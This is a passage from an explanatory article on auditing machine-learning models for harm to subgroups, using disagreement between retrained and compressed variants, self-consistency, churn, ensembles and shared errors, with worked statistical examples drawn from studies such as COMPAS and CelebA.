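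Marx and colleagues also computed both measures for COMPAS, a widely used set of records for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. For each person, they searched for the most accurate linear model that reversed that person's prediction, then checked whether its accuracy was within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 1 percentage point, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. When they instead trained 1,100 models with ordinary software and varied the settings, they found only 10% and 7%. Retrained models can therefore show that a prediction is unstable, but their agreement does not show that every equally accurate model would agree.

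Churn is a simpler measure, the share of examples on which two models predict different labels. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) introduced it to help developers judge whether a new version of a model was an improvement. If accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, churn can be from 1% to 19%. At 1%, every changed prediction is a correction, and labeling ten of them is enough to show that the new version is better. At 19%, only 10 in every 19 changes are corrections, and the developer needs almost 1,000 labels. An auditor who wants to know whether changes helped or hurt a small group may not have that many examples from the group.

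### Disagreement within one population

The scores used so far compare two populations of networks, so they miss disagreement that both share. If 30 baseline networks split 15 to 15 on a photograph and 30 variants do the same, the taxicab distance is zero, even though the label depends on which network the company deploys.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure this kind of instability by self-consistency, the probability that two different models from the same population agree about an example. If B models cast B₀ votes for one label and B₁ for the other:

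self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

The denominator is the number of ordered pairs of distinct models, and 2B₀B₁ is the number of those pairs that disagree. With 30 models split 15 to 15, the result is 1 − 450/870, or 0.48. It is slightly below one half because each model agrees with 14 others and disagrees with 15. A split of 20 to 10 gives 1 − 400/870, or 0.54, and a unanimous vote gives 1.

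| Baseline votes | Variant votes | Taxicab distance | Self-consistency, baseline | Self-consistency, variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30/0 | 30/0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15/15 | 15/15 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 20/10 | 10/20 | 20 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 30/0 | 20/10 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 30/0 | 0/30 | 60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The entropy of all 60 votes includes disagreement both within and between the populations, while Jensen–Shannon divergence measures only the disagreement between them. The second and last rows show why neither measure can replace the other. The entropy is 1 bit in both rows, but all of the disagreement is within the populations in the second row and between them in the last.

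Self-consistency requires only one population of models and no target labels. Subtracting its average over a test set from 1 gives the average churn between two models in the population. High self-consistency doesn't mean the models are right, since they may all make the same mistake.

The error rate for blond men in CelebA could arise because the networks split over each photograph or because they all misclassify the same ones. Self-consistency could distinguish these cases. It would be 0.52 for a typical split of 19 to 11, and 1 if the networks all misclassify the same photographs. An auditor could find these men by looking for unstable predictions only if the networks split.

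### Seeds, samples and arithmetic

How much models disagree depends on what the auditor changes between training runs. Cooper and colleagues use the bootstrap, which draws a new training set of the same size at random from the original, with repeats. Each new set leaves out about 37% of the original examples, so the models differ because of the data as well as the seed. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) compares both sources of variation and reports that neural networks varied more than logistic regression, a simple linear method. Decisions changed mostly near the cutoff, and changed less often with more training data.

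A new seed usually changes several things at once, including the starting weights and the order in which the network sees the training images. In Ko, D'souza and colleagues' *FAIR-Ensemble* (2023), image order caused most of the variation between runs. New starting weights had little effect when that order stayed the same. An auditor who changes only the starting weights could therefore underestimate the variation.

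Checking overall accuracy may not reveal a bad seed. In the speech experiments of *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, six seeds gave word error rates within 0.04 points of one another on speech like the training data, but up to 8.57 points apart on a different collection. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the ethnicity gap, and the degree of compression, which here means shortening the audio signal rather than shrinking the model's weights, accounted for 8.3%. Compression accounted for 87.5% of the variation in the gender gap and 90.8% in the age gap. When the training data grew from 460 to 960 hours, the seed was no longer the main source of variation in most of the fairness measures.

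A model can give different answers on different hardware even without retraining. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept a language model's weights fixed and changed only the precision of its arithmetic. A common faster mode changed 41 of 204,204 decisions on one graphics processor and 39 on another, but only about 22 of those decisions changed on both. No fairness verdicts changed under their main tests. The effect, about 0.02% of decisions, is far too small to explain the disagreement between retrained models.

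### Does instability fall on particular groups?

Two studies of COMPAS data seem to conflict on whether model disagreement differs by race. In records on violent rearrest, Marx and colleagues found that models with nearly equal accuracy gave conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of Caucasians. Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests (a method that combines many decision trees) on bootstrapped COMPAS data and found widespread instability but almost no difference in it between racial groups. About half the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, and for nearly a quarter the prediction was close to a coin toss.

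Ambiguity counts a person if even one model in a very large set disagrees with the baseline, while self-consistency measures how often typical models disagree. The studies also used different types of model, and Marx and colleagues' racial comparison concerned only violent rearrests. Both results can hold if more African-Americans would get a different prediction from some unusual model, while ordinary retraining affects the groups equally. An auditor who retrains a model 30 times would see something closer to the self-consistency result.

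Cooper and colleagues found that predictions were less stable for men than for women in Old Adult, a set of census records for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. They measured the area between the groups' distributions of self-consistency, which is zero when the distributions are identical. It was 0.127 between men and women, compared with 0.007 between racial groups in COMPAS. One likely reason for the difference between men and women is that more men in these records earn high salaries, so more of them are close to the cutoff. An auditor who inspected the unstable predictions would therefore look disproportionately at men, even if their main concern was women whom the model consistently rated too low.

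*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) summarizes an earlier finding that predictions vary most near the decision boundary and that this variation disproportionately affects minorities. But a group's distance from the boundary depends on the task, so this pattern won't always hold.

### When variance looks like unfairness

Cooper and colleagues argue that many reported gaps between groups come from testing too few models. Suppose a test set contains 100 people from each of two groups. In each group, every model classifies the same 60 people correctly and has a 50% chance of being right about each of the other 40. The expected error rate is 20% for both groups. But if those 40 outcomes are independent, a single model's error rates for the two groups will typically differ by four or five points. A researcher who trained only that model might report a disparity that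 would vanish or reverse with another random seed.

To reduce this instability, they built an ensemble, a group of models that makes one joint prediction. It uses the majority label when self-consistency is at least 0.75 and otherwise abstains. With 30 models, that would allow at most four dissenters. A two-stage version first replaces each model with an ensemble of its own, so it abstains less often. The table shows the gap between groups in percentage points:

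| Data and type of error | Average single model | Ensemble that abstains | Two-stage ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, false positives by race | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Old Adult, false negatives by sex | 6.3 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| New York mortgages, false negatives by ethnicity | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Cooper and colleagues say that dealing with arbitrariness brought nearly every task close to fairness. But in these three examples, both ensembles reduced the gap only for Old Adult, where it was still at least 4 points. The first column is better evidence for their argument, since the gaps for COMPAS and mortgages were already small when averaged over many models.

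The ensembles' figures also leave out the people on whom they abstained, whose cases someone still has to decide. For Old Adult, the error rate among those people was close to 40%, compared with 17% for the average single model, and the simpler ensemble abstained more often on men.

Averaging results over retrained models shows whether the training procedure tends to produce a gap between groups. But a company usually deploys one model, and that model may treat a group worse even if the retrained models don't on average. To find out, the auditor needs to test the deployed model on enough people from each group.

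Audit conclusions can be unstable too. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) describes repeated audits of data with missing demographic labels. The conclusion changed between runs 37.3% of the time with logistic regression and 41.1% with random forests.

### Do ensembles help the worst-served group?

If a group's errors come mainly from unstable predictions, combining models should correct many of them. Ko and colleagues tested this with ensembles of 20 networks that had the same design and training data. On the CelebA hair-color task, overall accuracy rose from 92.02% to 94.04%, and accuracy for what they call the protected male group rose from 9.44% to 21.80%.

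These must be the blond men, because 9.44% is exactly 17 of the 180 in the test set. The gain may be partly luck, because the starting figure probably came from one network that did unusually badly. A majority vote is right only when at least half of the networks are right, so it can be right about at most twice as many people as the average network. If 9.44% were the average, a majority vote could reach at most 18.9%, which is below the ensemble's 22%. This limit does not apply if the ensemble averaged probabilities instead of counting votes. Either way, the ensemble still missed 78% of the blond men.

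Ko and colleagues also compared churn on the ten classes that a single network classified best and the ten it classified worst. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, churn was 9.2% for the best classes and 33.2% for the worst. This supports the idea that disagreement is concentrated where models do badly. But accuracy on the worst classes was only 16.6%, and pairs of networks agreed on about two thirds of those images. Both networks could have been right on at most about 16.6% of the images, so they must have given the same wrong label to roughly half, and disagreement would not flag those mistakes.

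In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) found that ensembles often don't produce fairness between groups defined by age, sex or race. Ko and colleagues, who conclude that fairness emerges naturally from ensembles, defined groups by low accuracy instead. Schweighofer's team trained 1,000 networks on photographs of faces and chest X-rays and combined them into ensembles of ten. Accuracy improved on every face task. When the networks classified faces as young or old, accuracy rose by 2.2 points, but the gap between the sexes in how often they received the favorable label widened by the same amount. Some other gaps narrowed, and changes on the X-rays were small.

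Schweighofer and colleagues attribute the uneven benefits to differences in how much the networks disagree about each group. An ensemble can help only where its members disagree, and sometimes they disagree more about the group that is already better served. An audit therefore can't reliably use a group's share of the unstable predictions to measure how badly the model treats that group.

### Two types of model in critical care

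Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, compared a random forest and a logistic regression for predicting which critical-care patients would die in hospital. The data covered 253,308 admissions from two American databases. Adu Bonsu trained both models on part of the first database, then compared them on 50,650 held-out admissions from both databases, across 158 subgroups chosen in advance.

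The comparison used AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. An index combined the difference in AUC within each subgroup with its death rate, so disagreement counted more where patients were more likely to die. Nine subgroups had an AUC difference clearly above the study's minimum of 0.05. Eight of them were made up of cardiac patients or a subset of them, such as those aged 80 or older. Only the full cardiac group, with 3,386 patients, was large enough for an adequately powered result. None of the 158 subgroups met all the conditions for high priority.

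The random forest had an overall AUC of 0.802 and the logistic regression 0.753. This difference of 0.049 exceeds the study's tolerance of 0.02 for near-equal models, so Adu Bonsu does not treat the result as a measure of predictive multiplicity. The overall difference was also almost as large as the 0.05 minimum, so a subgroup could exceed that minimum just because the logistic regression did slightly worse there than usual. The random forest and gradient-boosted trees, another tree-based method, would have met the tolerance, since their AUCs differed by only 0.012.

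The results depended heavily on the choice of models. When Adu Bonsu compared every pair among five models, 67 subgroups exceeded the minimum for at least one pair, up from nine. The ranking of subgroups was also unstable. The index on the test data correlated at only 0.03 with the AUC differences on separate validation data.

Both models underestimated how many of the cardiac patients they rated most at risk would die. In the tenth of patients it rated highest, the random forest predicted that 44.6% would die, and 54.3% did. The logistic regression predicted 25.1% for its own highest tenth, and 40.4% died. An auditor who looked only at the difference between the models would miss that both predictions were too low.

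The study also required each patient's survival outcome and subgroup, so it doesn't test whether an auditor could discover the cardiac group without labels. Two models can have the same AUC in a group but rank its patients differently, so a difference in AUC doesn't measure how many of their predictions conflict.

### What retraining adds to a compression audit

Retraining shows which predictions depended on chance before compression. It also provides the control that the compression studies often lacked. For example, an auditor could use it to check how many of the float16 flips on ImageNet came from separate training runs. Retraining also works for random forests and other models that developers don't normally prune.

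But disagreement among retrained models can't reveal damage that compression causes. If 30 baseline networks all classify a photograph correctly and 30 pruned networks all misclassify it, there is no disagreement within either group, and only a comparison between the groups shows the change.

An auditor may not need many models to find unstable predictions. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) reports that, on eight chemistry datasets, disagreement between a model and one extra bootstrapped model predicted which answers would change on retraining better than the first model's entropy did. Khan and T found disagreement no better than entropy, but they tested whether it identified wrong answers, not unstable ones. Disagreement between two training runs can be expected to predict disagreement between others, and the chemistry test did not measure whether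 the unstable answers were wrong or involved a harmed group.

### Is instability itself a harm?

Cooper and colleagues argue that near-random decisions are unfair in themselves and that they cast doubt on the legitimacy of automated decisions. If a defendant's risk rating would change with the seed, the court can't justify the rating with the evidence about that person. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) raises a similar concern about software that removes posts, where the choice of seed can affect what people can say.

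The harm depends partly on what happens to people with conflicting predictions. Marx and colleagues suggest that developers consider giving them the favorable outcome. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) argues for this in decisions about punishment, so that the institution bears the burden of the uncertainty instead of the inmate. Under this policy, more people who go on to reoffend would be classified as low risk, though still far fewer than under the model currently in use.

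*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), however, argues that conflicting predictions are not inherently bad. When many models are almost equally accurate, a developer can choose one that treats groups more equally with little loss of accuracy. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and Yuan, 2025) recommends doing this deliberately. Some instability is also unavoidable when the evidence about a person is evenly balanced and the system has to give a yes-or-no answer.

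Removing the instability doesn't necessarily help the people affected, either. A company could train every version with the same seed, or train each new version to imitate the last, as Cormier and colleagues do for predictions the old version got right. Successive versions would then disagree less, but this wouldn't help a person whom every version misclassifies.

Instability is therefore a harm when it determines an important decision about a person for no good reason, and a group bears more of this harm if decisions about its members are unstable more often. This harm differs from a higher error rate. In Old Adult, predictions were less stable for men, while in Ko and colleagues' CelebA experiment, an ensemble of 20 networks still misclassified most blond men. Unstable predictions in a group are evidence of harm from instability, but an auditor needs target labels to look for a higher error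 rate.

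## Running an audit from a flagged list, and the harm it misses

The 2020 proposal ends with people inspecting a list of flagged examples. The procedure below adds controls that most of the experiments lacked.

1. Record exactly which version of the model users receive, including its compression and the software that runs it.
2. Build variants. If the deployed model is already compressed, use its uncompressed original as the baseline.
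3. Compare two baseline populations with each other to measure how much disagreement chance produces.
4. Choose a disagreement score and the number of examples to inspect before looking at any of them.
5. Draw a random comparison sample from the same data.
6. Shuffle the flagged examples and the comparison sample together, and have inspectors annotate them without knowing which are which.
7. If a group turns out to be more common among the flagged examples, measure its error rates on fresh data.

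### The audited version and the shipped version

Developers usually evaluate a language model at full precision, but most users get a compressed copy. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, argues that an evaluation is valid only for the version it tested. Rules such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly rely on evaluations, and Ferrara wants those evaluations to specify the configuration that users receive.

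The name of a compressed model is a poor guide to its configuration. In a later revision of his study, Ferrara measured the model files and found that two "3-bit" versions stored 4.0 and 4.3 bits per weight, because some parts of the model keep a higher precision. Such labels therefore overstate the compression, whereas Ferrara's article about the study says they understate it by a factor of 3 to 14. The measured figures are the better evidence, and they matter because the serious changes in the study appeared only at 2.8 bits and below.

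The software version can also affect the results. Ferrara ran three sets of tests on a different release from the baseline. Rerunning them on a common release cut one apparent rise in stereotyped answers from 3.5 points to 2.3, below the study's threshold of 3 points.

Developers already compare model versions informally. Some of those interviewed for *Model Compression in Practice* (2023), a study of people who compress models for phones and other devices, described demos that switch between the compressed model and one running on a server, so they could get a "feel" for the difference. Boggust and colleagues recount a case from these interviews in which an object detector's output became jittery after quantization, and nobody noticed until the team ran it on a device.

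Ferrara's study also illustrates the control in step 3. The models gave five randomly sampled answers to each prompt. Between the full-precision version of one model and its 8-bit to 4-bit versions, 9–13% of prompts changed in whether any of the five answers was stereotyped, which is about what sampling alone would produce. For a 1-bit model, 22.2% of prompts changed, against 16.6% expected by chance, so even there most of the changes could be noise.

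### A worked example

Suppose a company has 20,000 photographs, and 400 of them (2%) show members of a particular group. An auditor flags the 1,000 photographs with the most disagreement and finds that 60 show members of the group. A random sample of 1,000 would contain 20 on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4. The flagged count is about nine standard deviations above that average, so chance can't explain the excess.

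In a real audit, the auditor doesn't know the 2% in advance and has to estimate it from the comparison sample. If that sample also has 1,000 photographs and 20 show the group, the difference is about 4.6 standard deviations, which is still clear. If it has only 200 photographs and four show the group, the difference falls to 2.3 standard deviations. That is weak evidence if the inspectors recorded dozens of traits, since one or two of them could differ that much by chance.

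Even when the group is clearly overrepresented on the list, the list contains only 15% of the group and omits the other 340 people. Overrepresentation also doesn't show that the group is harmed, because the networks might classify its members as accurately as everyone else but by narrower votes.

The choice of score changes the workload. The table extends the example with invented but plausible numbers, assuming that the group makes up a smaller share of longer lists. It also assumes that two inspectors each spend 30 seconds on a photograph, for a total of one minute of labor.

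| Rule | Photographs | Labor | Group members found | Share of list | Share of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modal flips | 400 | 7 hours | 32 | 8% | 8% |
| Top 5% by distance | 1,000 | 17 hours | 60 | 6% | 15% |
| Top 20% by distance | 4,000 | 67 hours | 160 | 4% | 40% |

Inspecting the modal flips that Hooker and colleagues found on CelebA would take 7 hours for one kind of quantization and 17 hours for 70% pruning. Adding a comparison sample of equal size would double those times.

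A percentage cutoff fills the list even if compression changed nothing. The auditor could instead set a minimum distance, such as 20 out of 60, and apply it to both the real comparison and the control. If 1,000 photographs reach that minimum in the real comparison and 300 do in the control, roughly 30% of the list is probably noise. The auditor can then inspect the list from the top until the budget runs out.

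### Naming the group

Without knowing which photographs were flagged, inspectors record the same traits for every photograph, such as apparent age, headwear, lighting and whether the target label looks wrong. The auditor then compares how often each trait occurs in the flagged and unflagged photographs to find what the flagged ones have in common. The inspectors also shouldn't see the model's predictions, which could influence what they look for.

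The alternative, asking people to look at a list and name the problem, is unreliable. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested it in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) with 15 computer science students and a model that detects objects in photographs. Each student saw 12 sets of 20 photographs and described a group on which the model seemed to do badly. The researchers measured the model's accuracy on a sample of photographs matching each description, and counted the description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for that kind of object in general.

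Of the 136 descriptions with enough matching photographs, 51% were correct. The rate was 35% for photographs chosen at random from the model's mistakes, and 49% and 73% for photographs chosen by two slice-discovery methods. Only the 73% was significantly better than the 35%. A disagreement list is probably closer to the random mistakes, because it isn't sorted by appearance. It also contains photographs that the model gets right.

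Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, about the same as the average for the two slice-discovery methods, so a convincing pattern was no more likely to be real. Three students looked at each set, and all three described the same group for only 25% of the slice-discovery sets. An auditor should therefore have several people inspect each set and treat any group they name as a hypothesis.

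### Testing the group on fresh data

An auditor can't estimate the group's error rate from the 60 group members on the list, because the networks are often wrong about the photographs they disagree on. The comparison sample is unbiased, but it includes only 20 group members, too few for a reliable estimate. If the model is wrong about 10% of the group, the auditor should expect only two errors among those 20.

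Suppose the model's error rate is 5% for everyone else, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rate in the group at the usual 5% significance threshold. The auditor would need about 185 group members. Because the group makes up 2% of the data, finding that many would mean annotating about 9,250 new photographs, far more than the 2,000 in the inspection stage.

Searching for the group directly takes less work. Johnson and colleagues used an image-and-text model to rank photographs by how well they matched a description, then checked the best matches by hand to collect up to 40. But the best matches may be unusually clear examples of the group, and the audited model could do better or worse on them than on other members.

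If the suspected harm is missed diagnoses, only people who have the disease count towards the sample. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) audited models for 16 simulated diseases, with labels for 15 attributes such as age, income and insurance. For age, the largest gap in error rates between groups averaged 11 percentage points, but it was not statistically significant for any disease. The smallest age group contained only about 30 patients with the disease in question, so the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more. By the same formula, detecting a 5-point gap would take about 1,300 such patients in each group. Finding no significant gap can therefore mean either that the model treats the groups equally or that the auditor has too little data.

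To test whether compression caused the harm, the auditor also runs both baseline populations on the fresh data.

### Errors that every variant shares

The main harm the method misses is to groups that every model gets wrong. Any blond man whom all 60 CelebA networks misclassified would have a taxicab distance of zero and go to the bottom of the ranking.

Shared errors are common even among models from different companies. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, compared commercial systems on 11 datasets, with three systems for each task. Four of the datasets asked whether a text was positive or negative. With only two labels, an error that all three systems make produces no disagreement, so the published rates show how many of the best system's errors a comparison would miss:

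| Dataset | Best system's error rate | All three wrong | Best system's errors with no disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHOP | 7.8% | 3.9% | 50% |
| YELP | 4.3% | 2.1% | 49% |
| IMDB | 13.6% | 4.3% | 32% |
| WAIMAI | 11.0% | 6.5% | 59% |

If the three WAIMAI systems had erred independently, all three would have been wrong on only 0.3% of the texts. The lower figure for IMDB is not very reassuring, because one of the three IMDB systems was wrong almost half the time and so often disagreed with the others by chance.

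A list of disagreements can also miss more errors for some groups than for others. Toups and colleagues used 656 images to examine two models that classify skin lesions as malignant or benign. For the darkest skin tones, both models were wrong on the same image 8.2 percentage points more often than independent errors would imply, compared with 1.5 points less often for the lightest. A list of disagreements between these models would therefore tend to omit errors on dark skin. Two dermatologists also shared many errors, but without a significant difference by skin tone.

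The problem may be worse with more accurate models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, errors were more alike when models had the same developer or the same basic design. In both sets, more accurate models shared more of their errors. Pruned and quantized copies share a design and training data with the original, so they are probably among the least independent variants an auditor could choose.

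More varied models can reduce the blind spot. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on a benchmark. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The best model was wrong on 9.5%, and another model gave the correct answer for about five sixths of those errors. But weaker models also disagree with the best model when it is right, which makes the flagged list longer.

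The random comparison sample offers another defense if the auditor has target labels. In the worked example, suppose the model misclassifies every member of the group and has an overall error rate of 5%. The sample of 1,000 would contain about 50 errors, about 20 of them involving the group. The flagged list would contain no group members where 20 are expected, which is also a warning sign. But the auditor would notice either sign only if the inspectors recorded the trait that defines the group.

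### Bad labels and invisible groups

At the rate volunteers found on ImageNet, about 200 of the 1,000 flagged photographs in the example would have bad target labels. Such labels can make the model seem to harm a group when the annotators made the errors. Inspectors should therefore correct the target labels before calculating error rates. The developer can use the corrections whatever the audit finds.

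Software is a risky substitute for this check. Roy and colleagues built a diagnostic to tell whether a gap between groups came from wrong labels or from the model's reliance on misleading data. It classified all 144 controlled cases correctly. But when they gave it the wrong data columns to examine, it missed all 48 cases that the model had caused and gave no warning.

Inspectors also can't annotate attributes that don't show in a photograph, and religion, income and disability rarely do. In Roy and colleagues' simulated patients, the largest gaps between the groups of a single attribute were by neighborhood deprivation, income and insurance. They had built social inequality into the simulation, so this isn't evidence about real patients, but it illustrates what an audit by appearance could overlook. Inspectors with fuller records and knowledge of the field would see more. An audit with attribute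 labels is also limited to the attributes someone recorded.

### Privacy and computing costs

In the worked example, inspectors would record personal traits for 2,000 people, a tenth of the dataset, and the fresh-data test would add thousands more people. Inspectors would also be guessing at traits such as ethnicity, which people might describe differently themselves. However, they would record nothing about most people in the original dataset, and the fresh-data test requires only the one trait identified from the list. The auditor could also ask volunteers to supply that trait themselves.

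A second baseline population raises the number of networks to train from 60 to 90, unless the auditor splits the original baseline in two, which makes the vote shares less precise. Training this many networks is feasible for a small image classifier but not for a large language model.

Comparing a language model with its existing compressed copies requires no training. Ferrara's study used 457 hours of GPU time to generate answers from two models and their compressed versions. Using a single model's uncertainty instead, as Iofinova and colleagues suggested, takes even less computation.

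### Evidence from practice

The best-documented tool for this kind of comparison is Compress and Compare, which Boggust and colleagues at Apple released in 2024. It displays a family of compressed models as a tree and lets a developer sort classes or individual examples by how much each model's behavior differs from the original's. Developers can add their own measures of difference, such as KL divergence.

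In their CelebA case study, Boggust and colleagues first compared groups using attribute labels. At 99% sparsity, errors rose by 96.5% for older people and 72.3% for younger people. They then showed how to audit without attribute labels by sorting the photographs by the change in error rate. Unlike the 2020 method, this requires the target label to calculate the error. They described the most affected photographs as challenging, but did not measure how many came from a harmed group.

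They also watched eight compression specialists use the tool for up to an hour each, on models that classify everyday objects. One participant saw that accuracy on stoves had fallen by 22%, compared with a few percent overall. Judging by the photographs whose labels had changed, the model seemed to be confusing stoves with microwaves, and the participant proposed sending those photographs to a quality-assurance team. This is close to how an audit should work, except that the participant started from a list of labeled classes and nobody tested the explanation on new photographs. The study had no comparison group, and participants weren't asked to look for demographic harm. Several also worried that importing their own models would be difficult.

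A search of research papers found no case of anyone using disagreement among model variants to audit a deployed system for subgroup harm. The search did not cover news or company reports, and a company could run such an audit without publishing it. Toups and colleagues compared deployed commercial systems, but their analysis relied on target labels and, for skin tone, on attribute labels.

### What attribute labels add

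An auditor with attribute labels can measure accuracy for every recorded group, rank the groups, and measure again after an attempted fix. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, did this for models that classify the gender of a face. They combined demographic labels with conditions such as lighting and image quality, some of which they estimated with software. On one dataset, a model was 92.34% accurate overall but 65.91% accurate on the worst combination.

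That worst figure is probably imprecise. It equals 29 correct answers out of 44, which suggests the group had only 44 photographs, and the lowest score among many small groups is likely to be low partly by chance. Aslam and colleagues also trained each model from a single random start. The 26-point gap is too large to be sampling error alone, but it might be smaller in a second set of photographs.

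They then tried six fixes and measured each group's accuracy again. One fix cut the gap between overall and worst-group accuracy from 26.4 points to 16.7, but lowered overall accuracy to 89.41%. Another raised the worst group's accuracy to 74.19% and slightly improved overall accuracy. No fix worked best on all three datasets.

A flagged list can't support this kind of comparison, because a fix changes which examples the models disagree about, and a shorter list might mean only that the models now make the same mistakes. Even with labels, the worst group can change after a fix. No number of correct answers out of 44 gives 74.19%, so the worst group after the second fix was probably a different one. An auditor should therefore also report the accuracy of the group that prompted the fix.
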